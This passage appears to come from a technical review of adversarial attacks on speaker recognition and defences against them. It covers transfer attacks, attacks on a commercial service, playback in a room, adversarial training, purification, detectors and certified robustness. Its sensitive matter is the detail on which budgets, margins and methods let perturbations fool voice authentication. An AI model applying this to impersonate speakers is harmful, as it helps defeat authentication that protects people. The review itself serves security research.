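PGD, an iterative attack, transferred slightly better than the single-step FGSM in both directions. Earlier work in image recognition found that iterative attacks transfer less well than single-step ones, supposedly because they overfit the source model. The AS2T experiments also found that this pattern does not necessarily hold for speaker recognition.

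FGSM perturbations made on the large network lowered the small network's accuracy to 16%, compared with 19% for those made on the small network itself. This small difference fits the earlier suggestion that FGSM overshoots on the small network. The large network may provide a better direction for the perturbation.

These conditions favour transfer, because both networks use the same log-Mel front end and learned to recognise the same 251 speakers from the same recordings. An attacker building a substitute for someone else's system could rarely match all of these. The experiment also lacks a test with random noise at the same budget, so we can't tell how many of the errors came from transfer rather than ordinary sensitivity to noise. The large network may be especially sensitive, since Jati and colleagues suspect that it overfitted its training data.

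### One chosen speaker, on a different kind of system

Chen and colleagues used FAKEBOB for a harder goal, getting other systems to also name the chosen speaker. They made the perturbations on an i-vector system and a GMM system, each with five enrolled speakers, and raised ε to 0.05 with a high confidence margin. In the open-set task, the SNR was about 8 dB, so the perturbation's RMS level was about 40% of the speech's.

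The table shows how often perturbations from the i-vector system reached their target on other systems.

| Target system | Open-set identification | Verification | Closed-set identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| i-vector, one setting changed (five systems) | 100% | 100% | 88–100% |
| i-vector, different training data | 67.5% | 67.5% | 93.3% |
| i-vector, five settings changed | 72.5% | 80.0% | 73.3% |
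| x-vector | 40.0% | 38.3% | 25.3% |
| GMM | 5.0% | 5.0% | 30.7% |

The five settings were the type of acoustic feature, the number of features, the frame length, the number of Gaussian components and the length of the embedding. Changing any one of them made almost no difference. Training the target on audiobooks instead of celebrity interviews reduced success by about a third in the two tasks with an acceptance threshold. A result of 67.5% is impossible with 100 recordings but fits 27 out of 40, so some of these rates were probably calculated from only a few dozen recordings.

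Attacks made for the i-vector system mostly failed on the GMM system, but 62% of attacks made for the GMM system succeeded on the i-vector system in open-set identification. Perturbation strength does not explain the difference, because the average SNRs were almost the same (7.8 dB for the i-vector attacks and 8.2 dB for the GMM attacks). Across all the other open-set systems, perturbations made for the GMM system reached their target 34% to 68% of the time, with the lowest rate on the x-vector system.

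The closed-set results show part of what went wrong on the GMM system. The system named a wrong speaker for 88% of the attacked recordings but the attacker's chosen speaker for only 30.7%. An even spread of the wrong answers over the other four speakers would have given the chosen one 22%. The perturbations therefore hid the true speaker well but gave the attacker little control over which speaker the system named instead.

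The pattern was reversed on the x-vector system, which misidentified the speaker in only 38.7% of the recordings, but about two thirds of those errors were identifications of the chosen speaker. A perturbation can thus transfer as an untargeted attack but fail as a targeted one, or cause fewer errors overall but still produce the chosen speaker in most of them.

The FAKEBOB results and those of Jati and colleagues differ in too many respects for a direct comparison.

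| | Jati and colleagues | FAKEBOB |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Any wrong speaker | One chosen speaker |
| ε | 0.002 | 0.05 |
| Typical SNR | 30 dB | 6 to 10 dB |
| Direction of each step | The model's own gradient | An estimate from scores |
| Speakers the system can name | 251 | 5 |
| Training data of source and target | The same | The same, except for one target |

FAKEBOB had a much larger budget, which should help transfer, but it also had a harder goal and cruder gradients. Finding out which difference matters most would require running targeted and untargeted attacks at several budgets on the same pairs of models.

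### What a confidence margin costs in noise

The confidence margin κ makes an attacker continue past the source model's decision boundary, so raising it should improve transfer. Chen and colleagues tested this in open-set identification, with the i-vector system as the source and a version with longer frames as the target. They kept ε at 0.05, placed no limit on the number of steps, and raised κ from 0.5 to 5. Transfer success increased quickly and reached 100% at a κ of 4.5. Added to the source system's acceptance threshold of 1.45, that margin meant pushing the chosen speaker's score to about 5.95.

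They do not report the SNR for each margin, but two of their other experiments give an idea of the noise level. Both used closed-set identification with an ε of 0.05.

| Source system | SNR with κ = 0 | SNR with the margin used for transfer | Perturbation as a share of the speech's RMS level |
|---|---|---|---|
| i-vector | 12.0 dB | 6.6 dB (κ = 10) | From 25% to 47% |
| GMM | 16.7 dB | 6.1 dB (κ = 0.2) | From 15% to 50% |

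The two values of κ can't be compared, because the systems produce scores on different scales. The recordings in the two experiments may also differ, so the changes of 5 and 11 dB are approximate.

Raising the budget lowers the SNR even more than raising the margin does. At an ε of 0.002 and a κ of 0, the i-vector attack had an SNR of 30.2 dB. The transferable version's perturbation is almost 24 dB stronger, or about 15 times the RMS level. The high success rates for the small budget and the high transfer rates for the large one therefore apply to different adversarial recordings.

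### A service that returned only decisions

FAKEBOB needs a system's scores to estimate a gradient, and a commercial system may not reveal them. Microsoft Azure's speaker recognition service returned only the speaker's name and one of three confidence levels, so Chen and colleagues made perturbations on their own GMM system. They then submitted the perturbed recordings to an Azure system on which they had enrolled five speakers. Azure had rejected all of the original recordings.

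| ε | SNR | Accepted as the chosen speaker | Accepted as any enrolled speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.8 dB | 26% | 41% |
| 0.1 | 2.2 dB | 34% | 57% |

With 100 attacked recordings at the smaller budget and presumably as many at the larger one, the rise from 26% to 34% could be chance. The rise from 41% to 57% is less likely to be chance. Even with the perturbation 70% stronger, success rates stayed far below those FAKEBOB reached when it had access to scores.

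Azure's verification service, which required callers to speak one of ten fixed phrases, was much harder to attack. Chen and colleagues submitted 200 adversarial recordings, and the service returned an error message for 190 of them because they were too noisy. It accepted one of the remaining ten. The reported success rate of 10% is based on only those ten recordings, and the rate across all 200 is 0.5%.

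The rejected recordings had an average SNR of 8.8 dB, and the other ten averaged 11.5 dB. Chen and colleagues suspect that the service checked for noise before it ran the speaker model, and point out that such a check might also reject genuine callers in noisy places. An attacker's perturbation has to be strong enough to transfer but weak enough to avoid rejection, and very few were both on this service.

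These experiments date from 2019 and do not show how a current service would respond.

### Transfer at about 33 dB

Changing the direction of a perturbation can help it transfer to other models without adding more noise. Yao and colleagues designed their spectrum transformation attack to find perturbations that don't depend too closely on how one model weights the frequencies of speech.

The attack takes ten steps, like I-FGSM, but at each step it averages the gradients from 20 altered copies of the current recording. To make a copy, it adds random noise about as strong as the budget, divides the recording into short overlapping frames, and converts each frame to frequency components. It then multiplies every component by a random number between 0.25 and 1.75 and converts the result back to a waveform. The copies simulate models that give more or less weight to different parts of the spectrum,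 so averaging favours changes that would work on most of those models. The random alterations are used only to calculate the gradient and are not added to the adversarial recording.

Yao and colleagues' main experiment attacked 1,000 verification trials with a budget ε of 40, whose unit is unclear. In half the trials, the attacker tried to get an impostor accepted, and in the other half, to get the genuine speaker rejected. The table gives the share of impostors accepted for perturbations made on ECAPA-TDNN.

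| Attack | SNR | ECAPA-TDNN (source) | ResNetSE34L | ResNetSE34V2 | RawNet3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 30.1 dB | 52.0% | 13.6% | 8.6% | 13.0% |
| I-FGSM | 36.3 dB | 98.0% | 20.6% | 13.4% | 21.8% |
| I-FGSM with momentum | 32.5 dB | 97.2% | 25.4% | 20.8% | 26.8% |
| Conjugate gradient | 31.9 dB | 98.4% | 26.0% | 27.4% | 42.0% |
| Spectrum transformation | 33.4 dB | 97.6% | 37.0% | 33.8% | 54.0% |

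I-FGSM transferred better than FGSM to all three targets, although its perturbation was 6 dB weaker. Momentum improved transfer further, but it also made the perturbation almost 4 dB stronger, which may explain some of the gain. The spectrum transformation transferred better than the momentum and conjugate gradient attacks with a weaker perturbation than either, so strength does not explain its advantage.

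The paper's introduction reports a success rate of up to 70.5% for perturbations made on two models together and tested on RawNet3. This figure combines attacks meant to get impostors accepted with attacks meant to get genuine speakers rejected. The system accepted 56.0% of the impostors in that test, which implies that it rejected about 85% of the genuine speakers. Making a system reject someone is much easier than making it accept a particular impostor, so the combined figure overstates the risk of impersonation.

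Adding source models helped less than the spectrum transformation did. Using two source models instead of ECAPA-TDNN alone raised the share of impostors that RawNet3 accepted from 54.0% to 56.0%. With three, the share was 54.8%.

Yao and colleagues trained all four models on the same collection of celebrity interviews, which again favours transfer. But RawNet3, the only one of the four without a log-Mel front end, was the easiest target for perturbations from ECAPA-TDNN, so transfer does not require a shared front end. The tuning also favoured the attack, because the researchers chose the range of the random factors and the strength of the noise by measuring success on the three target models. An attacker without access to the target would have to guess these settings.

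Transfer was much weaker when the attacker had to make the system pick one of ten enrolled speakers. At an average SNR of 33.5 dB, the spectrum transformation succeeded on ResNetSE34L in 27.7% of closed-set attacks and 19.0% of open-set attacks. On ResNetSE34V2, the rates were 17.8% and 15.8%. I-FGSM stayed below 10% in all four tests, although both attacks succeeded at rates of about 99% or higher on the source model.

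FAKEBOB's transfer rate from i-vector to x-vector was 25% to 40%, not much better than Yao and colleagues' rate, though its perturbations were roughly 25 dB stronger. Yao and colleagues had true gradients and a source model closer to its targets. This supports the AS2T finding that the choice of models matters more than the perturbation budget.

### Results with a minimum SNR

Yao and colleagues tested how transfer depends on perturbation strength. They made perturbations on ECAPA-TDNN at six budgets from 5 to 50 and measured the error rate of ResNetSE34L under different minimum SNRs, replacing any adversarial recording that fell below the minimum with the original.

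The equal error rate rose for every attack as the minimum SNR fell. Below 40 dB, the spectrum transformation produced clearly more errors than the other attacks. Above 40 dB, where the perturbation was very weak, it did no better than plain I-FGSM, so a better perturbation direction could not fully make up for low strength.

Raising the minimum SNR affects these curves in two ways. It allows only weaker perturbations, and it puts more original recordings, which contain no attack, back into the test. A low error rate at a high minimum SNR may therefore mean that the remaining perturbations transferred poorly or that few remained. Reporting the success rate separately for recordings that met the minimum would distinguish these explanations.

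### Do saliency maps explain transfer?

Yao and colleagues studied why perturbations transfer between models by using saliency maps, which show how much each part of a spectrogram contributes to a speaker's score. Different models produced different maps for the same recording. A perturbation may therefore fail on a second model because it changes parts of the spectrum that the second model hardly uses.

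They then attacked a recording using ECAPA-TDNN as the source and examined the maps from ResNetSE34L. After I-FGSM, the map for the true speaker looked much the same as before the attack. After the spectrum transformation, the important regions had moved, and the map for the target speaker resembled the one for the original recording.

This is weak evidence about the cause. The paper shows only one example, and a map calculated from a score will probably change whenever the score changes, whatever the reason. A stronger test would be to use the maps to predict which perturbations will transfer and then check the predictions on new recordings.

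### A waveform model that was a poor source

Perturbations made on RawNet3 hardly affected the other models. With the spectrum transformation, the combined success rate was between 1.0% and 2.9%, about what the models' ordinary errors would produce. Yao and colleagues conclude that perturbations made through spectral features are better than those made from raw waveforms.

The experiment does not support that conclusion, because most of these attacks also failed on RawNet3, the source model. The spectrum transformation succeeded in only 2.5% of white-box trials, and the best attack in 20.5%. A perturbation that does not fool its source model provides little evidence about how well such perturbations transfer.

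RawNet3 was not robust either, since it accepted more than half of the impostors whose recordings carried perturbations made for ECAPA-TDNN. RawNet3's gradients may give a poor direction for an attack, perhaps because they often change sign from step to step.

A technical fault may also have affected RawNet3's results. The model made no identification errors on clean speech, but under five of the six attacks it misidentified exactly 90.0% of the recordings in closed-set identification. A model that named the same person every time would have the same error rate, because there were ten speakers with 100 recordings each. In open-set identification, RawNet3 rejected every recording. One possible cause is that the adversarial recordings reached the model on the wrong amplitude scale, but the paper does not discuss the result. SincNet, which also reads samples directly, was easy to attack, so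 RawNet3's behaviour is not typical of all such models.

### From transcription to speaker identity

A perturbation can also affect a model that performs a different task. Dar, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Phonetics on Speaker Identity in Adversarial Voice Attack*, attacked DeepSpeech, a speech-to-text model, and measured the effect on speaker embeddings. They used the Carlini-Wagner method on one recording from each of 109 English speakers to make DeepSpeech output 16 chosen phrases, from "yes" to long nonsense sentences.

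They compared the embedding of each altered recording with that of its original, using ECAPA-TDNN and a ResNet. They set the threshold so that only 0.1% of pairs from different speakers would match. With "yes" or "open the door" as the target phrase, every altered recording still matched its original. With "the quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog", 90.8% matched on ECAPA-TDNN and 98.2% on the ResNet. With a 19-word nonsense sentence, the figures fell to 44.4% and 71.6%.

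Dar and colleagues attribute much of this to the sounds in the target phrase, and say that fricatives such as "s" and "sh" were especially unstable. But "shhh she sees the sea fish" kept at least 99% of the matches on both models. Phrase length fits the results better. A longer phrase requires more changes to the recording, and the SNR fell from about 40 dB to about 15 dB for some of the longest phrases. Length, sounds and perturbation strength changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

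It also lacks a comparison with random noise. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 15 dB, random noise has 18% of the speech's RMS level and might shift the embeddings too. The tests with long phrases also included fewer speakers, 81 for the 19-word sentence and 47 for another.

The comparison may still understate the damage in normal use. An altered recording and its original contain the same words from the same microphone, which makes them easier to match than two different recordings of one person. A real system would compare the altered recording with a different one from enrolment, so a smaller drop in similarity could make the match fail.

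The experiment shows that the speaker's embedding moves away from the original but does not show that it moves towards any particular person's, so the effect is a loss of identity rather than impersonation. Perturbations made for speaker recognition may have little effect on speech recognition, since Chen and colleagues write that FAKEBOB's perturbations do not alter DeepSpeech's transcription.

### Playback in a room

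When a loudspeaker plays an adversarial recording, the microphone picks up something different from the original file. The equipment strengthens some frequencies and weakens others, the room adds noise, and sound reflected from the walls arrives slightly after the direct sound. At 4,000 Hz, a reflection that travels 4.3 cm further than the direct sound arrives half a cycle late and partly cancels it, though the same difference hardly matters at 200 Hz. The room therefore changes the fine structure of a perturbation in ways that depend on exactly where the microphone is.

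Chen and colleagues did not model these changes, but relied on the same large budget (ε = 0.05) and confidence margins as for transfer. They played the recordings through a portable loudspeaker in a quiet room of 10 by 4 metres, recorded them with a phone one metre away, and submitted the new recordings to each system.

| System and task | SNR before playback | Accepted as the chosen speaker |
|---|---|---|
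| i-vector, closed-set | 6.6 dB | 80% |
| i-vector, verification | 9.8 dB | 76% |
| i-vector, open-set | 7.8 dB | 100% |
| GMM, closed-set | 6.1 dB | 90% |
| GMM, verification | 7.9 dB | 100% |
| GMM, open-set | 8.2 dB | 100% |
| Azure, open-set | 6.8 dB | 70% |

The Azure figure covers only recordings that had already fooled the service as files. If 26 of the original 100 fooled it and 70% of those survived playback, the overall success rate was about 18%.

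After playback, the GMM system accepted all of the adversarial recordings in both verification and open-set identification. It rejected 62% of genuine recordings in verification and 65% in open-set identification, compared with about 5% for the original files. Unlike the genuine recordings, the adversarial ones had been made with a confidence margin, which raised their scores far enough above the threshold that they still passed after playback lowered them.

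None of these perturbations was subtle. Listeners rated recordings that had survived playback and heard noise in most of them. Chen and colleagues do not report what share of the recordings at an ε of 0.002 survived, so the success rate in a room at that small budget is unknown.

Success fell quickly with distance. The next table is for the i-vector system in open-set identification.

| Distance from loudspeaker to phone | Speech level at the phone | Attacks that succeeded | Genuine recordings rejected |
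|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m | 70 dB | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 m | 68 dB | 100% | 0% |
| 1 m | 65 dB | 100% | 0% |
| 2 m | 62 dB | 70% | 5% |
| 4 m | 60 dB | 40% | 10% |
| 8 m | 55 dB | 10% | 32% |

At four metres, the system still accepted 90% of the genuine recordings but only 40% of the adversarial ones, so distance degraded the perturbation more than the voice. Reflections are a likely reason. In open air, the sound level would fall by 6 dB each time the distance doubled, or by 30 dB between the nearest and furthest positions. It fell by only 15 dB, which suggests that much of the sound the phone recorded at eight metres was reflected.

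Background noise reduced the attack's success more gradually. Chen and colleagues played white noise in the room while the speech reached the phone at 65 dB. Success fell from 100% in the quiet room to 75% with noise at 45 dB, 57% at 60 dB and 20% at 65 dB. More than half of the attacks therefore still worked at 60 dB, even though the noise was stronger than the perturbation, which arrived at about 57 dB. The system also rejected 30% of genuine users' recordings at 60 dB and 40% at 65 dB.

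The equipment affected the attack's success rate less than the distance did. With three loudspeakers and two phones, the success rate at one metre ranged from 75% to 100%. These tests did not include liveness detection, which tries to distinguish a person from a loudspeaker.

An attacker can also prepare a perturbation for the room instead of relying on strength alone. In the AS2T attack, Chen and colleagues simulate reverberation, background noise and equipment distortion, and calculate the loss on the altered recording. They report that this made the attack considerably more robust in simulated playback. O'Reilly and colleagues also used simulated rooms to prepare their masking attack, which reached 90% at 3.5 metres, compared with 40% for FAKEBOB at four metres. The masking attack's SNR was roughly 18 dB, about 10 dB higher than FAKEBOB's. The systems, rooms and tasks differed, but the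 gap suggests that preparing for the room can replace some of the extra noise. A perturbation at 18 dB is still about four times as strong, relative to the speech, as one at 30 dB.

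## Do defences hold outside the budget they were built for?

Defences mostly don't hold outside the budget they were built for, although few researchers have tested this directly. A defender can train the model to resist attacks, process each recording before it reaches the model, or try to detect and reject attacked recordings. Researchers have usually tested each defence at one budget, and often against attackers who did not know about it. Many defences that did well in such tests failed once the attacker took them into account.

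### Adversarial training also has a budget

Ordinary training chooses the model's parameters θ to minimise the average loss on the training recordings. Adversarial training instead minimises the average of the worst loss that an attacker could cause:

minimise over θ the average of [ max L(x + δ, y, θ), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

The maximisation inside the brackets is an attack that the defender runs on the training recordings while the model learns. The defender therefore also has to choose an ε, and the formula does not train the model against larger perturbations.

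Jati and colleagues used ten steps of PGD for the inner attack, with an ε of 0.002, and trained on equal numbers of clean and attacked recordings. They also tried FGSM as the inner attack and, as a third method, Lipschitz regularisation, which penalises the model if a small change to a recording changes its output too much. The table gives each model's accuracy, with an ε of 0.002 for the three infinity-norm attacks.

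| Test recordings | Ordinary training | Trained on FGSM | Lipschitz regularisation | Trained on PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94% | 82% | 96% | 92% |
| FGSM | 25% | 20% | 44% | 73% |
| Carlini-Wagner, infinity norm | 2% | 9% | 10% | 58% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 0% | 0% | 0% | 43% |
| Carlini-Wagner, l2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 9% |

Only training on PGD gave any protection against 100-step PGD, and it lowered clean accuracy by two percentage points. Training on FGSM did not help against FGSM itself. FGSM takes only one step, which approximates the worst case poorly, so the model may have learned to resist the particular perturbations it was trained on without becoming more robust in general.

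The 43% is probably too optimistic. Jati and colleagues varied the number of PGD steps and found little difference beyond 20, but they always used a step size of ε/5. Chen, Zhao and colleagues trained a similar network on 251 speakers in the same way. Its accuracy under PGD was 54% with steps of ε/5 and 47% with steps of ε/40, though the second figure comes from a random subset of the recordings.

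Jati and colleagues varied the attack's ε from 0.0005 to 0.005 without retraining. Accuracy generally fell as ε grew, but the PGD-trained model did better than the others at every ε tested, so its training helped even at 0.005, two and a half times the ε it was trained with.

### Why the l2 attack still succeeds

Jati and colleagues suggest that PGD training fails against the l2 attack because it uses the infinity norm, which limits the change to each waveform sample. An attacker without that limit can make large changes to a few samples, and the model was not trained on such perturbations.

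However, the 9% and the 43% are not directly comparable. PGD cannot exceed a perturbation of 0.002, whereas the l2 attack has no fixed limit and can keep adding noise until it succeeds. A defence may therefore force the attacker to use a stronger perturbation without raising accuracy.

The experiments of Chen, Zhao and colleagues show this effect. The l2 attack fooled their network on every recording, with or without adversarial training, but adversarial training lowered the average SNR from 55.9 dB to 37.0 dB, which means the perturbation had to be almost nine times as strong. At 37 dB it was still weaker than a typical PGD perturbation at an ε of 0.002, which fooled the same network less than half the time. The difference in norm may explain why the l2 attack succeeded more often, but that attack also ran for at least nine times as many steps.

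### Why training with white noise does not help

Adding random noise to the training recordings takes much less computation than running an attack on each of them. Jati and colleagues tried white Gaussian noise scaled to the attack's ε of 0.002. Accuracy on clean recordings rose from 94% to 95%, but accuracy under FGSM fell from 25% to 17%, and under PGD it stayed at 0%.

Random noise mostly cancels out. In a linear model with 48,000 equal weights, it would need an RMS level of about 0.44, far louder than the speech, to change the output as much as an adversarial perturbation of 0.002. Training with noise at 0.002 therefore exposes the model to much smaller output changes than an attacker can cause.

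### Removing the perturbation from the recording

A defender can also leave the model unchanged and transform every recording to try to destroy any perturbation. Chen, Zhao and colleagues built a test platform called SpeakerGuard and tested 22 such transformations against seven attacks. Four transformations work on the samples, for example by rounding or smoothing them, and three change the frequency content. Seven are audio codecs such as MP3. The other eight are versions of the researchers' own method, feature compression, which groups similar feature frames into clusters and replaces each cluster with its average. The clustering starts from randomly chosen frames, so the result varies from run to run.

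The table shows the accuracy of an i-vector system with ten enrolled speakers when the attacker does not know about the defence. PGD and FAKEBOB use an ε of 0.002, and κ is the confidence margin of the l2 attack.

| Defence | Clean | l2, κ = 0 (53 dB) | l2, κ = 20 (42 dB) | l2, κ = 50 (30 dB) | PGD (31 dB) | FAKEBOB (31 dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 6.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 19.8% |
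| Added random noise | 89.2% | 89.1% | 88.9% | 78.5% | 81.2% | 95.4% |
| Average smoothing | 98.1% | 96.8% | 20.1% | 0% | 0% | 47.5% |
| AMR, a telephone codec | 96.8% | 94.8% | 67.2% | 24.6% | 15.9% | 94.2% |
| AAC, variable bit rate | 99.8% | 89.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| Feature compression | 94.0% | 91.4% | 74.0% | 42.0% | 20.8% | 85.5% |

With added noise, accuracy is oddly higher under the FAKEBOB attack than on clean speech. The FAKEBOB result may come from a different set of recordings.

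The weakest l2 perturbations were by far the easiest to erase. Strength alone does not explain this, because FAKEBOB's perturbations were much easier to erase than PGD's at the same SNR. FAKEBOB stops at its first success, so a small disturbance can move the recording back across the decision boundary, whereas PGD continues past that point. Quiet perturbations are therefore fragile mainly because they barely cross the boundary. Raising κ from 0 to 50 to make the l2 perturbations harder to erase lowered their SNR by 22.5 dB.

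### When the attacker knows about the defence

In an adaptive attack, the attacker treats the defence as part of the target. If g is the transformation, the attacker calculates the loss on g(x + δ) instead of x + δ, to find a perturbation that still works after the transformation. If g is smooth, the gradient passes through it as it does through a log-Mel front end. If g is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. Rounding and codecs have no useful gradient, so the attacker applies the real transformation when calculating the loss but ignores it when calculating the gradient.

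Most of the 22 transformations became ineffective against such attacks. Added noise, the best defence in the table, failed against white-box attackers who averaged over the randomness. Accuracy with variable-rate AAC fell by 70 percentage points under the l2 attack at κ = 0, although the perturbation was at most 4.1 dB stronger than before.

Codecs with a constant bit rate resisted attack better. The l2 attack needed perturbations 18 to 20 dB stronger to defeat the constant-rate versions of MP3 and AAC. Chen, Zhao and colleagues found that these codecs alter the waveform too much for the attacker to ignore them when computing the gradient, and they expect a better approximation to succeed. The apparent robustness may therefore come from a weakness in the attack. Randomised transformations also still resisted attackers who saw only scores or decisions, because the randomness disrupts their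 search.

The benefit of adapting SirenAttack, another score-based attack, to a defence also depended on the budget. At an ε of 0.002, adapting it to smoothing, down-sampling or filtering did not make it stronger. At 0.02, the adaptive version lowered accuracy by at least 16 percentage points more than the ordinary one.

### Feature compression with adversarial training

Combining a transformation with adversarial training doesn't always help. Adding smoothing or down-sampling lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy under adaptive 100-step PGD from 54% to about 44%. Feature compression was the most successful addition.

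| Model | Clean | PGD, initial settings | PGD, tuned settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99.1% | 0% | not reported |
| Adversarial training | 95.7% | 53.8% | 47.0% |
| Adversarial training and feature compression | 97.8% | 85.5% | 60.6% |

Chen, Zhao and colleagues tuned the attack separately for each defended model. Against feature compression, they averaged each gradient over 275 random draws instead of 50 and took smaller steps. The combined defence's advantage shrank from about 32 percentage points to 13.62, the figure the paper highlights. More draws or more steps did not reduce the advantage further, but a different kind of attack might.

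The combined defence also raised the number of gradient calculations PGD needed per recording from 100 to 27,500. The l2 attack succeeded almost every time at a margin of 25, but only at an average SNR of 15.6 dB, where the perturbation's RMS level is about 17% of the speech's.

Adversarial training gave no protection against Kenansville, which distorts speech by signal processing instead of following a gradient. Accuracy was 0.03% with and without the training, and feature compression raised this to about 40%. The attack's recordings were heavily distorted, with an average SNR of 8.7 dB on the i-vector system.

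### Detecting attacks by rebuilding the speech

*MDD* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model, a network trained to recover clean data from noisy data, to detect and remove attacks. It masks 10% of the Mel spectrogram, adds noise, and reconstructs the speech using an automatic transcript. The reconstruction should keep the voice but lose the perturbation. The detector compares the speaker verification scores before and after this process and flags the recording if they differ by more than a threshold.

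Bai and colleagues set the detection threshold using only clean speech and trained the diffusion model without any attacked recordings. They tested the model on 1,000 recordings attacked with 50 steps of l2-bounded PGD against ECAPA-TDNN. It detected 98.0% of them at a false alarm rate of 10%, and 96.9% at 5%. As a purifier, the model reduced the equal error rate under attack from 73.2% to 18.0%, but raised it on clean speech from 1.4% to 4.0%.

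The paper claims that the method generalises across attack types, but these results cover only one. The paper does not report the budget or SNR, and the attacker did not adapt to the detector. An adaptive attacker would look for a perturbation that survives reconstruction, which would also keep the two scores close together.

In the later paper *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a similar diffusion purifier got most of its protection from adding noise and little from removing it afterwards. They therefore trained a network to choose the noise for each recording. They report that this also works against attackers who know about the defence, and that processing takes only 1.4% of the recording's duration. The chosen noise still includes a random part, so the protection depends on how many draws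 the attacker averages over, as it did for the added noise in SpeakerGuard.

Purification can change a recording more than the attack did. When Bai and colleagues added a denoiser to improve the sound, the purified recordings scored 21.1 dB on a variant of SNR that ignores differences in overall level. FGSM at an ε of 0.002 typically gives about 30 dB.

*A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) compares three kinds of perturbation removal, designed with no, partial or good knowledge of the attack. All three reduced the perturbations' effects.

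### Detecting attacks after playback

Wang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection*, built a much larger test set, AdvSV 2.0, with about 630,000 attacked recordings totalling 800 hours. They attacked four speaker verification models, separately and in groups of three, using PGD with an ε of 0.01, five times the usual 0.002. They replayed most of the recordings in a soundproof studio, using three loudspeakers and three phones 30 centimetres away.

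At this distance, every attack on ECAPA-TDNN still worked after playback, but only 33.5% of those on RawNet3 did. The RawNet3 figure rose to 66.9% when the attack included a neural network that simulates playback. The paper doesn't report an SNR. For speech with an RMS level of 0.065, this budget allows an SNR as low as 16.3 dB, but the attacks stopped once they succeeded, so many probably had a higher SNR.

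Wang, Lei and colleagues trained a detector only on genuine speech. It takes features from several layers of wav2vec 2.0, a pre-trained speech model, learns a region that contains the genuine recordings, and flags anything outside it. They compared it with an earlier detector that rebuilds the speech and checks whether the score changes.

| Detector | Equal error rate | Attacks missed | False alarms, audiobooks | False alarms, celebrity interviews |
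|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild and compare scores | 19.8% | 30.0% | 5.2% | 17.3% |
| Basic detector trained on genuine speech | 37.4% | 38.1% | 8.0% | 65.7% |
| Full version | 11.2% | 11.2% | 2.6% | 19.9% |

The full version used genuine interview recordings in training to adjust to that kind of speech, and it still flagged one in five of them as attacks. The false alarm rate could be higher on a new kind of recording.

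The detector never trained on attacks, so every attack in the test was new to it, but all were variants of PGD at a single budget, and none was designed to evade the detector. This is a serious gap because Kamel and colleagues warn that adaptive attacks can bypass existing countermeasures against fake and replayed speech.

The comparison may also be flawed, because the detector could score well by recognising the playback equipment and ignoring the perturbation. About 93% of the recordings in AdvSV 2.0 had passed through a loudspeaker and a phone, while the genuine recordings came directly from speech collections. Testing the detector on replayed genuine speech would show whether it does this.

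### Are quieter perturbations harder to detect?

We don't know whether the two 2025 detectors work outside the budgets they were built for, because no results have been published for either at several perturbation strengths. Detectors that compare scores before and after purification could become more or less reliable as attacks get stronger. A perturbation that barely gets an impostor accepted is easy to remove, but removing it may change the score only slightly, especially if the impostor's original score was close to the threshold. An attack with a larger confidence margin changes the score more if the purifier removes it, but is more likely to survive. Testing one detector on l2 attacks with increasing confidence margins would show which effect is stronger.

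### What a defender can guarantee

All these results depend on which attacks the researchers tried. A certificate instead proves that no perturbation within a given radius can change the answer, even if the attacker knows everything about the system.

The usual method is randomised smoothing. The defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the recording, classifies each copy, and takes the most common answer. If that answer has a probability of at least p, and p is above one half, no perturbation with an l2 norm below

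R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can change it, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9993) is about 3.2.

*Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (2019) applied randomised smoothing to a small speaker identification network and found that certified accuracy rose when the system first classified the speaker's gender. In *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2021), Joshi, Villalba and colleagues found that smoothing also worked well in practice against infinity-norm attacks, although its guarantee covers only the l2 norm.

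*Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (Park, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) indicates the scale of such guarantees by reporting certified radii for spoken keywords and environmental sounds. For one-second keyword clips, the median certified radius ranged from 0.008 (an SNR of 84 dB) at a σ of 0.0025 to 0.064 (66 dB) at a σ of 0.02. The paper also cites work that extends certification to speaker recognition.

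These radii are on a different scale from the budgets above because Park and colleagues normalise each clip, to an RMS level of 1 judging by their SNRs. For speech with an RMS level of 0.065, their largest median radius corresponds to changing every sample by about 0.00003, roughly one 16-bit step.

The number of noisy copies limits these radii. In each case the median radius is about 3.2σ, the most that 10,000 copies can certify at the confidence level used, even if every copy gets the same answer. A million copies would raise this maximum by only about 36%, so a much larger radius requires more noise.

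An l2 certificate of radius R covers an infinity-norm budget of ε on n samples only if R is at least ε√n. For one second of speech at an RMS level of 0.065, covering an ε of 0.002 with 10,000 noisy copies would require noise about 1.2 times as strong as the speech. For three seconds, the noise would need to be about twice as strong as the speech. The model would still have to recognise the speaker in almost every noisy copy.
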